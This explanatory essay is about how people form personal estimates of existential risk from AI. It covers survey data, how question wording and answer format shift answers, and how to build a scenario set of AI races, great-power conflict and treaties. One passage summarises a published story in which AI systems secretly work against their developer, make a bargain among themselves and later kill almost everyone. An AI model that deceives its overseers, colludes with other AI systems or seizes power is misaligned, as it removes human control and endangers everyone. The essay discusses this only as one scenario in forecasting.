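# How Scenarios of AI Conflict and Cooperation Shape Personal Estimates of Existential Risk

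## What a personal estimate of AI existential risk measures

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. AI researchers, company heads and journalists now publicly give widely differing estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99% and quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calling the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10–20%, and told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

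A person can go beyond a gut feeling about existential risk from AI by listing several scenarios (an open race between AI developers, a war between great powers, a treaty with inspections), judging how likely each one is and how dangerous it would be, and combining these judgments. Whether this helps depends partly on what the final number measures.

### Degrees of belief

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from the frequency of past fires. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, so P(doom) has to be a subjective probability, meaning the degree of belief that one person holds at one time, given what that person knows. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea in the 1920s and 1930s, defined it in terms of betting. Your probability for an event, in percent, is the price in cents at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar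 if the event happens. Bets work poorly for extinction because nobody would be left to collect, but a person can compare the risk with a game of chance instead. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red, has a P(doom) of 10%.

Two people can hold different subjective probabilities without either making a logical error, because they know different things or weigh the same facts differently. So Scribner is right that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, if that means a measurement everyone must accept, but some estimates can still be better than others.

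### Which catastrophe, by when, and on what assumptions

People mean different things by "doom". Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, identifies at least four questions behind the published figures: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

Extinction, the clearest outcome, means that no humans remain. Disempowerment leaves people alive but permanently unable to steer what happens to them. Forecasters also use a third category, global catastrophe, which the relevant studies define as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. At today's population that is over 800 million deaths, but it could still leave some seven billion people to recover, so a global catastrophe need not be existential. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one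 would be existential but would not count as a global catastrophe under this definition. Extinction cannot be more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", because the second category includes the first.

Estimates that use looser terms measure something different again. Scribner charted data from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from false information between 2025 and 2030 at 12.8%. That term must include much that falls short of the end of humanity.

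Disempowerment is the hardest to define. When the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, asked attendees about it, one replied that a future in which human preferences kept a major influence would not count, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now. Even if these respondents expected exactly the same future, their estimates could differ because they define disempowerment differently.

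An estimate's deadline and assumptions also matter. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three estimates of the probability of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

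Globaia converts dated estimates to yearly risks by assuming that the risk is the same every year. If P is the chance of disaster over n years and p is the yearly risk, then 1 − P = (1 − p)ⁿ, because getting through the whole period means getting through each year of it. On this conversion, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, and 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Irving's 50% has no yearly equivalent. The conversion shows how much a deadline matters, but a constant yearly risk is a crude assumption for AI. Someone who expects the danger to arrive with the first superhuman systems would put most of the risk in the years around their arrival.

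Williams's figure is also a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that another one happens. In symbols, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). It leaves open how likely B is. To get from Williams's 70% to an overall estimate, a person needs two more numbers: the chance that the world does go without regulation or a slowdown, and the risk if it doesn't. Take some made-up values. Someone who accepts the 70%, thinks the unregulated course 40% likely and puts the risk at 10% otherwise gets

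0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.34.

A second person who shares both risk figures but thinks the unregulated course is 90% likely gets 64%. Their estimate differs from the first person's 34% because they disagree about politics, not AI, but you can't tell that from the two estimates alone. When B is a whole scenario, the probability of existential catastrophe given B is that scenario's conditional risk.

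### What anyone can check

A person's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. Suppose someone puts extinction at 8% and "extinction or disempowerment" at 5%, and a bookmaker trades tickets that pay a dollar on each outcome. The bookmaker sells this person the extinction ticket for 8 cents and buys the other ticket from them for 5. Whatever happens, the bookmaker ends up at least 3 cents ahead, so the person has accepted a certain loss. Incoherence is often less obvious. The person who arrived at 34% above might have been telling friends for years that the risk is about 5%, in which case that figure or one of the three inputs has to change. Anyone can check their estimates for coherence with pen and paper, without knowing how AI will turn out.

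Passing the coherence test proves rather little, though. A person who gives extinction 99% and survival 1% is coherent. Most people want a forecaster to be calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them occur.

Testing whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and human extinction offers at most one. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, survival provides little evidence about which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.4% chance, another gives it 3%, and humanity is still here in 2101. The first had given survival 99.6% and the second 97%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.03. Against a forecaster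 who had said 25%, the factor is still only about 1.3. The closest substitute is the same people's record on questions that do resolve, but it is debatable how far skill at those carries over to extinction risk.

### Whose estimates

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) presents its newest results, from a survey it ran in December 2024. Globaia reports that the median risk estimate was 10%, with no time limit, and that this was double the median in the 2023 survey.

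That earlier survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), is the source of a much-quoted 5% estimate. It questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. A mean three times the median usually comes from a minority with very high answers. For example, if nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

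The doubling depends on which earlier question the new figure is compared with. Grace and colleagues asked four differently worded questions about outcomes of this kind, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the 2023 median as 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

Someone who gives a 5% estimate can still be optimistic about AI overall. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, and 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

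Much lower numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, made forecasts and debated them, but the two groups did not reach agreement. Grace and colleagues report their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The AI experts' figure is uncertain because they were only some of the 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk who took part, and the 95% confidence interval around their median runs from 0.49% to 10%. A separate group of 15 experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%.

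The high-end estimates come from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. Before the meeting, in February 2026, the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

| Group | When they answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
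|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (survey of 1,580) | December 2024 | Catastrophe from advanced AI | None | Median 10% |
| AI researchers (1,321 answers) | October 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
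| Summit attendees (59) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The figures in the last column answer different questions, so they can't be read as a scale from calm to alarmed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the Summit asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Both differences can only raise a coherent person's estimate, so some of the gap between 0.38% and 25% would exist even if the two groups agreed about everything. The 2023 survey is harder to compare with the Summit, because its restriction to AI lowers the estimate and its lack of a deadline raises it. Citations can also change what a figure is said to measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% from a 2023 survey of AI researchers as "extinction risk", but the questions that Grace and colleagues asked under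 the heading of extinction all included disempowerment.

The date of an estimate also matters, but is hard to correct for. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But the median risk estimate for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

Estimates also depend on how respondents were chosen. AI Impacts selected people by where they had published, which yields experts on AI who, as Grace and colleagues concede, may lack skill at forecasting. The tournament's organisers recruited by forecasting record and by expertise. The Summit's organisers invited people already engaged with existential risk and acknowledged that such a sample probably leans towards concern. One critic objected that they had also chosen guests partly for sharing a particular cluster of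 ideas. Selection of this kind can outweigh all other influences on an estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard, asked an adapted version of the 2023 question, gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. The adapted wording included an added "unimpeded" parenthesis, and more than two years had passed since the original survey, but the paper lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the high mean.

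The tournament's organisers have also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. They ask experts, superforecasters and members of the public questions about AI in repeated waves, and many of these questions will resolve fairly soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

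### Changing a number, improving it, and using it

Suppose someone with a P(doom) of 5% spends an afternoon on scenarios of war, racing and treaty-making, and ends with 12%. An experimenter could measure this change by asking for the number before and after, but those two numbers wouldn't show whether the estimate had improved. The person may have discovered a danger they had overlooked, or one danger may only have become more vivid, and there will be no outcome to check this against. Whether the scenarios improve decisions is a separate question, because they can do so without changing the estimate. The same person could finish the afternoon back at 5%, but having noticed that nearly all of that risk comes from one scenario, and so have good reason to support a different policy.

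## Wording the question and choosing how to answer it

Someone who wants to build a P(doom) from scenarios first has to specify the outcome, the date by which it would happen, its cause and the assumptions the estimate depends on. They also have to choose whether to answer in percentages, odds or another format. This choice can matter a lot. When researchers switched from percentages to odds and added some examples of rare events, the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000.

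### The outcome

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the chances of extinction and global catastrophe by 2100, from any cause. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the results in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Experts put the chance of extinction at 6% and of global catastrophe at 20%, compared with 1% and 9% for superforecasters.

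The experts and superforecasters both gave catastrophe a higher probability than extinction, but they disagreed less about catastrophe. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters', compared with six times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate is a crude calculation, but it suggests that the experts expected about 30% of such catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 11%. So part of the dispute over extinction is about whether the survivors of a catastrophe would recover.

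Differences in the outcome being forecast can be much harder to spot. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another 774 the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The wording of the outcome may not fully explain the gap, because only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations had first been asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

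Survey organisers can also ask about one event and report the answers as if they concerned another, as LEAP's organisers did in their first wave of questions in 2025. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. They then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the organisers reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

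Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't tell you the candidate's chance of winning. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will still disagree about what they have lived through. The share they should expect is

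0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215,

so an honest answer of 21.5% would come from someone whose probability is less than half that.

Bouchard also complained that the question offered only three scenarios and no "none of these" option. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so a panellist who expected less progress still had to count it as "slow". One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the organisers would add the words "best matching" to the results. But he or she defended asking about votes, because people may never agree on which scenario came true, whereas the organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward whoever predicted them well.

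By 2 December 2025 the organisers had reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario fits best. The new wording doesn't correct the answers of people who misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so, and nobody knows how many others gave the probability of rapid progress instead of a share of votes.

### The deadline

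The tournament's median estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The medians were 0.0001% and 0.02% for extinction by 2030, and 0.03% and 1.1% for extinction by 2050. The ratio between the two groups' medians falls with later deadlines, from 200 for 2030 to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100.

A later project at the institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. Rodriguez and Harris report that the worried group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included AI causing the population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing. For this wider set, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Some of the sceptics' increase must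 come from the wider set of outcomes, but Karger reads the results as a strong disagreement about when the danger will come. A P(doom) estimate with no deadline doesn't show this kind of disagreement.

Estimates also depend on whether people supply the probability or the date. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers fixed years and asked how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by then. They gave others fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. The date at which the chance reached 50% was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 can check this by also asking in which year the cumulative chance would reach 5%, and seeing whether the answer is still 2050.

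### The cause

The often-quoted 5% median from the 2023 survey came from a question about AI advances in general. Another version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or disempowerment. People could also use obedient AI systems to cause such an outcome, so the probability for loss of control can't be higher than the probability for AI in general. But 51% of the 661 people who got the narrower question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the 1,321 who got the broader one.

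No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question, and a gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. The gap still explains why the narrower question had a median of 10% rather than 5%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or above. When a third version added a 100-year deadline to the broader question, 41% of respondents answered at least 10%.

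For conflict scenarios, the harder problem is deciding which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If one state sabotages another's AI project and the dispute escalates into a nuclear war that nobody survives, AI was the motive, but no AI system killed anyone. This war belongs in P(doom) under a broad rule that counts any catastrophe that would not have happened without advanced AI. It would be excluded under a narrow rule that counts only catastrophes AI systems carry out or supply the weapons for. Two people using different rules could therefore agree on exactly how a war between great powers would go and still report very different risks from AI. The broad rule suits an estimate meant to inform policy on AI races and treaties, because a treaty that prevented such a war would have prevented a catastrophe.

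### Assumed conditions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that their wording promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that machines will one day be able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich argues that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarming conclusions.

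The point about assumptions is arithmetically sound. Suppose a researcher thinks that such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing and a 10% chance of causing an extremely bad outcome if they do, and that there is no risk without them. The researcher's overall risk estimate is 5%, but their survey answer would be 10%, so quoting that answer as their P(doom) would double their actual estimate.

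It is less clear that this distorted the survey's main results. Only one of the four questions about extinction-level outcomes contained the assumption, and it received the lowest estimates, with 38% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10%. For that question, respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have lowered their estimates for the worst one and masked an effect of the assumption.

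Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to test. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, made the related complaint that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern is important, and that at least one survey should include the question.

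Grace and colleagues had also given different wordings to random subsets of respondents to measure the effect, paid people to take part, and revealed little about the survey's contents in advance. About 15% of those they contacted took part, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so people already very worried about AI probably didn't dominate the sample. But these precautions mostly concern who answered. Every respondent was asked about extinction-level outcomes, so comparing answers within the survey can't show whether raising the subject increased their estimates.

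Scenarios can help address both complaints. Anyone who works with them has to spell out how the catastrophe would come about, the explanation van Erven found missing, and can keep assumptions out of the main question. A condition such as "assuming no regulation" or "if development is unimpeded", the sort that the Harvard survey added, describes one course of events among several, so it should be a separate scenario with its own probability.

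### Percentages or odds

Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, describes them as largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were close to those of the experts and superforecasters. Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger at first thought there had perhaps been no need to ask the specialists.

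The researchers then surveyed the same sample again using a different method. They first showed people ten events of known probability, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they asked people to estimate the chance of each catastrophe as "1 in X". The median for human extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI 1 in 30 million. The first figure is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

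It is tempting to conclude that odds make people give lower answers than percentages do. The design doesn't allow this, because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percent | Extinction by 2100: 5% | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | Extinction by 2100: 1 in 15 million |

To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to fill in the empty cells, ideally by assigning each person at random to just one cell. The choice of examples also needs testing, since a list of dice rolls and shared birthdays might have left the answers much higher.

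Some evidence suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list in further work with the public, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" rather than a particular number. The answer of 1 in 15 million is therefore no more trustworthy than 5%. A habit of thinking in whole percentages also cannot fully explain the high answers, since the same public sample, answering in percent, gave a median of 0.001% for AI-caused extinction by 2030.

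People can attach surprising numbers to mild opinions. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers are less susceptible because of their quantitative training. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, the opposite of what you'd expect if practice with rare events lowered estimates. But people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to think about it, so this is weak evidence. Even if the effect on experts were a thousand times smaller than the effect on the public, it would still be large enough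 to reduce a 5% estimate to well under 1%.

Other choices of format have smaller effects. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people who marked their answer on a line from 0% to 100% were less likely to answer exactly 0%, 50% or 100% than people who typed a number, especially if they were not good with numbers. Such a line is too coarse for an estimate below 1%, but it may help someone who says "50%" to mean they have no idea. Words alone are a poor substitute for either format. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,202 people's readings of probability statements matched a standard scheme better when the statements used numbers, with or without words, than when they used words alone.

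### Stating your own question

It helps to write down the question with its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer turned out to be yes, and then test the wording on awkward cases. One possible wording is "By the end of 2100, will humanity have gone extinct, or permanently and severely lost power over its future, in a way that would not have happened without advanced AI?" The answer is no if an engineered virus that AI helped to design kills 95% of people but the survivors rebuild. It is yes if everyone lives comfortably but AI systems make every important decision and nobody could take the power back. The wording doesn't settle the case where a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else for good, so it needs another sentence. Whether a loss of power is permanent may not be obvious in 2100 either, and it is better to admit this than to ask what experts would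 say, which would repeat LEAP's problem.

The next step is to answer in percent, put the answer away, and answer again as "1 in X". For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages with decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Using the same denominator for every figure, such as 2 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000, avoids this mistake.

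Someone whose two answers disagree can compare them with events of known frequency. Runs of heads from a fair coin work well because their probabilities are easy to calculate and cover the whole range, so the list of events is less likely to bias the answer.

| Heads in a row | Probability | About as likely as |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% (1 in 4) | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, Summit attendees' median |
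| 5 | 3.1% (1 in 32) | AI-caused extinction by 2100, AI experts' median |
| 8 | 0.39% (1 in 256) | AI-caused extinction by 2100, superforecasters' median |
| 18 | 0.0004% (1 in 262,144) | Death from lightning over a lifetime |
| 24 | 0.000006% (1 in 16.8 million) | Extinction by 2100 from any cause, the public's median in odds |

Suppose someone answers 5% in the first format and 1 in 500, or 0.2%, in the second. They find the catastrophe clearly more likely than nine heads in a row (1 in 512) and clearly less likely than five (1 in 32), but can't decide about the runs in between. They should record a range of 0.2% to 3%, with a best guess inside it, say 1%, for calculations that need a single number. The range shows how far the estimate can move before the person notices a difference. It is not a confidence interval, and a better-informed person's estimate could fall outside it. Karger similarly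 suggests that people who put the tournament's forecasts into a model should add some uncertainty for the method of asking. The exact wording and the date should be recorded with the figures, because otherwise it may be unclear later whether the person's view changed or the question did.

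## Writing the scenarios and judging how likely each is

After wording the question, a person needs a list of scenarios and a probability for each. Published AI scenarios are the obvious source, but most were written to widen readers' thinking, and a scenario can do that well and still be useless for calculating a probability.

### Exploring futures and dividing up 100%

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. The think tank chose them for being diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. A policymaker can test a plan against all five without knowing how likely each one is. But dividing 100% probability among them would make no sense, because the future may resemble two of them at once, or none.

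Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, deliberately gave their scenarios no weights. They built a library of crises for governments to prepare for, covering four kinds of threat: concentration of power, loss of control, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, they took three yes-or-no properties, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and collected scenarios for all eight combinations. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they picked the most severe. This makes the library varied, but the number of scenarios of a given type doesn't show how likely that type is. They mention an older American list in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which doesn't mean that 80% of future disasters would.

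Some experts think governments can do without exact probabilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That works for preparations, since a plan may be worth having whether the risk is 2% or 20%. But anyone who combines scenarios into an overall P(doom) has to decide how much weight to give each one. Giving them all equal weight is a poor choice, because the result then depends on how many scenarios happen to be on the list.

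The list has to be a scenario set before anyone can assign probabilities to its scenarios. Exactly one scenario in a scenario set will happen, so the scenarios can't overlap or leave gaps. People looking back should also be able to agree on which one happened.

### Conflict between whom?

"Conflict" and "cooperation" can describe relations between states, between the companies that develop AI, between AI systems and people, or among AI systems. A scenario can have cooperation in one of these relations and conflict in another. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, the US and China race each other and then make peace on terms negotiated by their AI systems. The AI systems secretly make a bargain of their own and later kill almost everyone. Both the states and the AI systems cooperate in this ending,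 so cooperation in a scenario does not by itself imply low risk.

It is better to sort futures by what states and developers do, and to let each scenario's conditional risk account for how AI systems behave. Sorting by all four relations at once is confusing, and including a scenario such as "AI systems turn on humanity and win" makes the exercise circular. The conditional risk of that scenario is 100% by definition, so its probability is just the person's whole P(doom) for AI takeover, and writing the scenario down doesn't help them estimate it.

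### What the published scenarios vary

*AI 2027* follows a single course of events until late 2027, when an American company finds evidence that its best AI system is working against it. In the "race" ending the company keeps using the system, and in the "slowdown" ending it switches to safer ones. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They gave neither ending a probability, and the two can't form a scenario set because both assume that AI will rapidly automate AI research.

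Sarma and colleagues summarise a dispute about how to read such detailed stories. Supporters think the detail is useful because critics have to say which step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can make an implausible story. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 11% likely (0.8¹⁰). Such a story can still be useful, but a scenario set should contain broad classes of events, with *AI 2027* as one example of how a class might play out.

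Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute vary government strategy instead. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four paths:

- In "Light-Touch", governments mostly leave AI companies alone.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to control it.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", states hold each other back by threatening to disrupt AI projects.
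- In "Off Switch and Halt", states build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and can then use them.

Barnett and Scher recommend the last path but don't assign probabilities to any of them. Their paths are useful for choosing a policy, but the same government strategy can lead to different outcomes. A US National Project could end in an American monopoly, a war or a treaty, and someone estimating risk needs to distinguish between these outcomes.

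In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would try to sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and expect the threat to deter such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. They give no probability that deterrence will hold, which matters for anyone borrowing the idea because a world in which the threats work is a very different scenario from one in which states carry them out.

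In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act out an AI race with no scripted outcome. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. They found that races were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but it then became doubtful how robust those agreements were. The share of games that ended in agreement isn't a good estimate of the probability of a real agreement, because the players weren't heads of state and the organisers had chosen the rules and the starting position. Sarma and colleagues report that in RAND's 2024 AI exercises, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined advanced AI and how much time they thought they had.

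An older project came closer to putting probabilities on its scenarios. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and tensions between the US and China, and paired them with crowd forecasts. Forecasters can estimate the chances of events that would be more likely in one scenario than in another, which is easier than estimating the chance of a whole scenario.

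### Five scenarios with boundaries

The scenarios below are invented examples, and other people could reasonably divide up the possible futures differently. Each scenario describes the state of the world at the end of 2035. With an earlier date, nearly all the probability would go to things staying as they are. With a date as late as 2100, the world could have passed through every scenario in turn. If an existential catastrophe begins before the end of 2035, the scenario that counts is the one that matched the world just before the catastrophe.

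To find the right scenario for any future, read down the table and stop at the first description that fits.

| Order | Scenario | It happens if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B. Great-power conflict | By the end of 2035, two major powers have fought a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths, or one has stopped another's leading AI project for at least a month by sabotage |
| 2 | D. Verified limits | At the end of 2035, an international agreement that includes the US and China halts or caps frontier AI development, and inspectors check compliance |
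| 3 | C. Partial coordination | In 2034 or 2035, binding rules in the US or China, or an agreement between them, delayed or blocked the training or release of a frontier model on safety grounds |
| 4 | A. Open race | At the end of 2035, at least two developers or states are still competing to build more capable AI |
| 5 | E. Remainder | None of the above |

"Major powers" means the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Because of the reading order, every future falls into exactly one scenario. The order also means that if a war in 2029 frightens the world into signing a treaty with inspections in 2032, that future counts as great-power conflict, even though the treaty is in force at the end of 2035. Anyone who thinks this sequence is likely should give it its own scenario.

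The thresholds settle some cases that people would otherwise argue about. In *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese AI project, but they do little damage. The one-month rule therefore keeps the story out of B, where it would belong if every attempt counted. Secret sabotage is harder to classify under any wording, because an AI company may never learn why a training run failed.

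A war over Taiwan would count as B only if American or other major-power forces fought China. Even if those forces stayed out, the war could change the AI race. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that in a war that wasn't mainly about AI, the US might keep its lead in computing power. It would probably lose access to chips made in Taiwan, but it would still have the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's Arizona factory and would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. A person who accepts this argument can leave a war without outside forces in A or C and take it into account when judging the risk there.

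Most of Barnett and Scher's paths now fit into these scenarios. Light-Touch is an open race, and Off Switch and Halt counts as verified limits once an inspected halt or cap is in force. Threat of Sabotage belongs in B only if someone successfully carries out the threat. A US National Project is part of an open race while others compete with it, and belongs in the remainder if it wins outright.

The remainder, E, also covers a future in which AI progress stalls and developers give up. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a lasting stagnation is plausible and would change the whole strategic picture, but they mostly assume that progress continues and don't develop the alternative. If careful analysts leave out a future they consider plausible, one person's list of scenarios probably has gaps too. E should therefore get more than a nominal probability, and any part of it that starts to look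 likely should become a separate scenario.

### Past wars and treaties

A base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, is a good starting point for scenario B. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, and no two major powers have fought a war on that scale in the 73 years since. One simple estimate for such a run comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which Sarma and colleagues mention because the researcher Tom Davidson adapted it to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The rule starts by treating every possible yearly risk as equally plausible, then adjusts for the peaceful years. After n years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

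m / (n + m + 1).

For the nine years from 2027 to 2035, this gives 9 / (73 + 9 + 1), or about 11%.

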